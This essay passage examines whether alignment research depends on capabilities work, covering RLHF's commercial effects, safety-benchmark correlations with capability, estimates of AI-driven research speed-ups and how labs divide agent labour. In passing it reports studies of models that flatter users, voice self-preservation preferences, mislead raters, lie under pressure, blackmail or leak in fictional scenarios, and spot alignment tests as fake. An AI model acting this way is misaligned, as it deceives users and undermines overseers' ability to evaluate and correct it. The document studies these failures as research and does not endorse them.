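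Carlsmith finds none of the alternatives to automation more comforting. A long global pause would give researchers more time, but somebody would still have to do the research. Carlsmith also considers enhancing human researchers, for instance by running detailed copies of their brains on computers. This might preserve human values better than training an AI does, but scientists would first have to develop the technology, probably with AI help and while other AI development was paused. People could also hope that alignment turns out to be easy or that superintelligence is a long way off, but they can't control either.

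Carlsmith's argument is a good reason to use today's agents for alignment research, assuming that companies would spend enough of their AI labour on it, but a much weaker reason to build the next agent on schedule. He wants developers to hold back capabilities even if automation succeeds, because doing years of safety research during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would be extremely dangerous. A laboratory can use agent N's help and still refuse to train N+1 until the assessment is good enough, if it is able to wait.

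## Whether alignment research depends on capabilities work

Waiting helps only if alignment researchers can make progress in the meantime. If they need ever stronger models, a laboratory that stops building them also slows the research it is waiting for. People who say that alignment depends on capabilities work may mean any of five things:

- researchers need capable models to study;
- researchers need capable models to do some of the work;
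- methods that make a model better aligned also make it more useful, which speeds up capabilities;
- scores on safety tests rise along with general ability;
- companies give safety as a reason for building the most capable models.

A company could be right that alignment researchers need strong models to study and still be wrong that safety justifies building the next one, so each claim needs its own evidence.

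### Models to study and models to employ

Some failures hardly occur in weak models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and measured how much their alignment deteriorated. Models with four and eight billion parameters barely changed, while DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, changed the most. The trend relies heavily on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and one model with 20 billion improved. Still, a researcher with only the small models could easily have missed emergent misalignment.

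This is a good argument for giving alignment researchers access to large models, but all 13 models already existed. It supports building larger ones only if researchers have little left to learn from current models, which seems unlikely while sycophancy and reward hacking remain unsolved. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen with systems much closer to being dangerous, because those systems can show the failures that matter most. If he is right, researchers need plenty of time with such systems, and a laboratory that replaces its models every few months gives them less.

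Alignment research also needs capable models as workers, since an automated alignment researcher has to be able to run experiments. But any improvement that makes agents better at running experiments also gives capabilities researchers better agents. Alignment progresses relative to capabilities only if alignment research speeds up more than capabilities research does.

### The dispute over human feedback

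Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between answers, is the standard example of alignment research that also made AI easier to sell. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), soon after OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

Christiano argued that it is hard to work on difficult alignment problems before anyone has tried the basic solution, RLHF. Debate and recursive reward modeling use many of the same techniques. RLHF also produces realistic examples of failures that researchers want to study, such as models that mislead the people rating them. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought imitation of good examples worked nearly as well commercially, and that companies would have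 adopted RLHF eventually. Avoiding RLHF might also have hidden how capable models already were, so that investment would have arrived later but more suddenly.

Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Christiano about this before, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano found this implausible until he learned that Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. On that basis, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano thought might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that the full effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks. Habryka expected the extra money to do perhaps three to five times as much to speed up advanced AI as other AI investment, and he also worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

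They agreed less about how much of this was due to RLHF. Christiano credited ChatGPT's convenient chat window and the public's ignorance of how good language models had become. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which apparently lacked RLHF and which he called "economically unviable". That comparison relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney. Commenters also compared two OpenAI models. Only the later one used RLHF in this sense, but their training data may also have differed.

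Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers had achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they were responsible for the acceleration. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has real effects even if someone else would have done it later, so one has to weigh the benefits against the harms.

The benefits depend on how RLHF affected alignment. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists evidence that larger models trained with RLHF flatter users and express harmful preferences for self-preservation. Christiano agreed that RLHF research is not automatically alignment research and wanted more work on questions that human judges cannot easily evaluate.

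Nobody measured the days and weeks in this argument, so it is weak evidence of how much alignment research speeds up capabilities. It does give a general reason to expect some effect, since customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask.

### Do safety scores measure safety or ability?

Capabilities work would look like safety work if more capable models automatically scored better on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

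They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After rescaling each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capability score is

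$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, w_j$$

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results, because models that are good at one of these tests tend to be good at the others. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, the correlation is

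$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The two ranks differ by 1 for four of the models and match for the other, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. In the results below, a positive figure means that more capable models did better on the safety test.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
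|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, a task used in scalable oversight research | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
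| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Comparing the safety benchmarks with this figure slightly overstates their tie to general ability, because they were correlated with a combined score, which contains less noise than a single test and so correlates more strongly with other measures. It is fairer to compare them with the capability benchmarks' own correlations with that score. The score captures 71% of the variation in the rescaled capability benchmarks, and this share is the average of its squared correlations with them, so a typical capability benchmark has a correlation of about √0.71 ≈ 84% with the score. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come very close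 to that, so by this measure they are almost as closely tied to general ability as the capability benchmarks are.

Ren and colleagues suggest that capability improves a model's moral knowledge but not necessarily its behaviour. This is the difference between knowing what people want and caring about it, though they warn against relying on that difference without measuring it.

The choice of formula can also affect how closely a measure tracks accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score improves with accuracy as well as calibration. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error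 alone.

A high correlation with capability suggests that ordinary progress will improve a safety property, so alignment researchers may do more good elsewhere even if the property is important. A benchmark with a low correlation may still be invalid. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They also recommend that developers claim safety progress only when safety has improved more than expected from gains in general ability.

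#### What later studies found

Later studies mostly support the distinction between knowledge and behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says it believes when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (the correlation between compute and honesty was −59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.10) between a model's general quality and its tendency to choose safe actions.

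Comparisons between models from the same company also show capability improving without improvement in the safety traits tested. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scores on a graduate-level science test rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, but *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found no net gain in resistance to sycophancy. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

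The exact correlations depend on which models are tested, though. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more knowledgeable models completed more tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40. Models from different developers also differed in safety at similar levels of knowledge, which suggests that developers' choices matter, though the study cannot establish the cause.

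A correlation may even change sign as models grow. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) found that better reasoning was associated with worse TruthfulQA scores among eight small models from one family, but with better scores among large models from several families. These figures may therefore not hold for the next generation of models.

"Safety" may refer to several different quantities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A company can therefore raise its model's BBQ accuracy by improving the model's reasoning.

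### How closely each agenda is tied

Alignment research includes several agendas, and they depend on capabilities to different degrees. Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to make decisions. A rough comparison looks like this:

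| Agenda | Need for stronger models to study | Effect on models' usefulness | Feedback available to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Moderate: methods must work on each new model | Often large, as with RLHF | Many benchmarks, some closely tied to ability |
| Interpretability | Moderate: small networks are enough to start | Some, when it reveals the cause of a fault | Few agreed scores |
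| Evaluations | High: every new model needs testing | Indirect: developers may train toward a published test | Quick results that people must interpret |
| Agent foundations and other theory | Low | Probably small in the near term | Computers can check proofs, but not whether a definition is right |

Evaluators are less able to wait than other alignment researchers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Evaluators' need for new models is not a reason to speed up capabilities work, because a slower pace would give them more time with each model.

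Supporters of theoretical alignment research argue that it can advance without new models. They say that current training methods do not determine which goals a superhuman system would pursue, and that good behaviour in weaker models is poor evidence about those goals. In their view, researchers would first have to understand which training processes lead to an aligned system, and they can use mathematics to work on that. One supporter, writing before GPT-5 existed, could name only Vanessa Kosoy and a couple of others working on a direction that might succeed. If that was right, the field lacked researchers, and building a stronger model would not directly have helped.

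Christiano makes the main opposing case. He thinks much early alignment theory addressed parts of problems that RLHF solves and missed the important ways in which RLHF fails. Some of that theory matters only if learning from feedback takes impractically many examples. Theorists without experiments had no good way to discover this. He also says that Yudkowsky often dismisses plans as too complicated to work, apparently without drawing on experience of getting things to work.

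Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research. They found that verbal arguments were bad at predicting which benchmarks would correlate with capability. For example, similar arguments can be made for studying misleading text and jailbreaks, but only resistance to misleading text rose strongly with capability. This is a fair criticism of theorists who make claims about today's networks, but it applies less to agent foundations, which does not try to predict benchmark results.

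Stronger models could still help with theory by doing some of the research. Models that prove conjectures in mathematics can presumably prove theorems about idealised agents. Theory might then gain a great deal from using capable models, even though it is the agenda that least needs them as objects of study, provided that people can supply definitions worth proving things about.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

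*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, found in October that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, though it was taking over some parts of the work with people still involved. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two accounts may cover different periods, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting AI help that improved the models without shortening the whole research process.

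The estimates for Anthropic are higher. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson discusses a METR assessment of the company and puts the speed-up from AI labour at about twofold. Thomas Kwa had reached a similar figure in METR's *Notes* in July, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

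The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, so Anthropic's jump may be the same change happening later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

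OpenAI's pretraining data raise the same difficulty. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

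The curve does not show what caused this striking change. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary human research. On this account, the later gains came from catching up on scale. Broader capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

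In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts. The forecasters who wrote it all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast depends largely on whether that estimate is accurate.

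A twofold speed-up at a leading laboratory seems plausible on this evidence but is not established, and it may not have happened at every laboratory. These estimates also cover AI research as a whole, so they cannot show whether alignment research is keeping up.

### Would agents help both kinds of research equally?

Suppose agents do a share *s* of some research *k* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

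$$S = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents work ten times faster than people on the tasks they can do. If they can do 80% of capabilities research but only 50% of alignment research, capabilities research becomes about 3.6 times faster and alignment research about 1.8 times faster. Even if the agents were a thousand times faster, alignment research would not become more than twice as fast, because people would still be doing the other half.

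The main reason to expect such a difference is that capabilities work has clearer scores. An agent can tell within hours whether a change lowered a small model's loss. Alignment scores are harder to interpret, and may become more so as models get stronger. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an alignment test looked fake or seemed to be a trap. Good behavior in an obvious test is much weaker evidence of alignment than solving a hard problem is of capability.

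The opposite argument is that capabilities research needs more computing power than alignment research does. Extra agents cannot make a three-month training run finish sooner. If waiting for such runs takes up half of capabilities research, the share that agents can speed up falls to 50% in the example, and the two kinds of research are level again. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the view that computing power is already a severe bottleneck, but not the view that it will become one. Much alignment work can use short training runs on small models, as Anthropic's August study did, so a shortage of computing power would probably hurt capabilities research more.

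Which effect is larger may depend on the research agenda. Agents already work well on post-training against fixed benchmarks. Human judgement limits conceptual work, and more computing power does not ease that limit.

### Who decides what the agents work on

Companies decide how to divide their agents' time, and they have an interest in describing the agents' work as safety work. Ren and colleagues warn that companies may present capability gains as safety progress to look responsible, especially under public pressure. OpenAI gives help with alignment as one reason for building an automated researcher, but that reason is strong only if the researcher spends its time on alignment.

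One sceptic doubts that AI companies will assign most of their human-level AIs to alignment, because they already assign most of their human employees to capabilities. If it made sense to put most of the AIs on alignment, it would make sense to do the same with the people. A company might answer that the balance should change once its models become dangerous. The sceptic replies that rivals will then be only months behind, so the company will again have a reason to keep prioritising capabilities.

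Others think a small share might be enough. A company that always spends 5% of its resources on alignment would spend far more labour on it once agents multiplied the total. But they would multiply capabilities labour too. Let *C* be the capabilities work that separates today's models from dangerous ones, measured in years of work by one unaided researcher. Let *a* be the share of labour that goes to alignment, and let *S*ₐ and *S*꜀ be the speed-ups of alignment and capabilities research. The alignment work that researchers finish before the dangerous models arrive is

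$$A = C \times \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{S_a}{S_c}$$

The total amount of labour does not appear in the formula. Ten times as many agents would finish the same alignment work in a tenth of the time, but the dangerous models would also arrive in a tenth of the time. If *C* is 10,000 researcher-years and the speed-ups are equal, a 5% share produces about 530 researcher-years of alignment work. With the speed-ups of 1.8 and 3.6 from the earlier example, it produces about 260. Raising the share to 20% increases that to about 1,250. The formula treats all labour as interchangeable, but it shows why the split between alignment and capabilities work matters more than the total amount of labour.

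It does not say how much alignment work is enough. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes measuring this separately for each risk, as a burden *B* that grows with a model's scale *N*:

$$B(N) = a_r N^{\alpha}$$

Here *aᵣ* is a constant for the risk. If *α* is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model, and a fixed share of resources could keep up with it. In a first test on small text classifiers, the computing power needed to defend them against attacks grew with an exponent of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. This is encouraging for that one risk, but the study does not claim that the result holds for leading AI assistants, and nobody has estimated an exponent for scheming.

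Predictions of how much companies will spend on alignment vary widely. Christiano once expected it to receive 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risk looked. The critic debating him expected 1% to 5%, and doubted that more money and time would produce useful research. OpenAI made the best-known pledge in 2023, promising 20% of its computing power, but its plan for a dedicated team did not survive the company's reorganisation.

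More recently, Pachocki suggested that laboratories pace development by adopting common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not crossing a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, a drawback that OpenAI accepted. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss curve, and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

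A binding limit could do more for alignment than a fixed percentage. While a company waits at the limit, its alignment work continues and its models get no closer to being dangerous. The formula does not account for this. The company would also have a commercial reason to move agents to alignment, because it could not release a stronger model until that work was done. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. A company could stay within a limit on loss alone while still making its agents more capable.
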